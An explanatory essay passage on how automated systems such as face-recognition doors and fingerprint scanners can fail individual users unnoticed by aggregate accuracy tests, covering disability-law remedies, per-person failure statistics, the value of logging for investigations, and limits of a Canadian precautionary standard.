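Suppose a face-recognition door always rejects a tenant with a rare form of facial paralysis, and none of its other 10,000 users has the condition. The failures lower overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and no subgroup test will find them. The tenant would also struggle to bring an ordinary claim of indirect discrimination, because they can't easily show that a group is at a disadvantage.

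Disability law is more helpful here, because parts of it protect individuals. British employers must make reasonable adjustments for a disabled worker, such as providing a key in place of a fingerprint scan, and the worker can ask for one without knowing the system's error rate. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers hiring tests that screen out "an individual with a disability", as well as those that screen out a class of disabled people, unless the test is job-related and necessary. Under both laws, an employer generally has to know about the disability, so the worker may have to disclose it. A scanner may work just as badly for a bricklayer with worn fingerprints, who may not be legally disabled. European data protection law gives people, disabled or not, some rights to human intervention in fully automated decisions with serious effects.

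An operator can also get the missing statistic from a person's own record. The door fails 1.5% of attempts by well-covered users. If failures are random, the chance that one such user fails at least five times in 20 attempts is about one in 100,000. Among 9,800 such users, the chance that this happens to anyone is less than 10%. An operator who sees five failures in 20 can therefore be fairly sure that something is wrong for that person, without knowing the cause or asking about a disability. To do this, the operator has to keep a log of failures, but should delete it after a short time because it also records when people come and go.

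Repeated attempts don't help when the first error is a collision or an arrest, so investigators have to work out what happened in that single case. After Herzberg's death, they established a cause from the car's records without knowing how often the system made errors with people pushing bicycles. They could do this because the car had stored the data and a public body had the power to demand it. If nobody logs a police face search, investigators have no such record to examine.

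The Canadian standard forbids organisations from using a lack of "quantifiable certainty" as a reason to delay protecting disabled people from threats of serious or irreversible harm. Read broadly, this rule could block useful systems, including driverless cars that injure fewer people than human drivers do, whenever someone imagines a serious failure. The rule is easier to defend when there is a specific reason for concern and the precaution is easy to take. If a wheelchair user reports that a robot drove towards her, the company can change how the robot gives way before it knows how many others have had the same experience.
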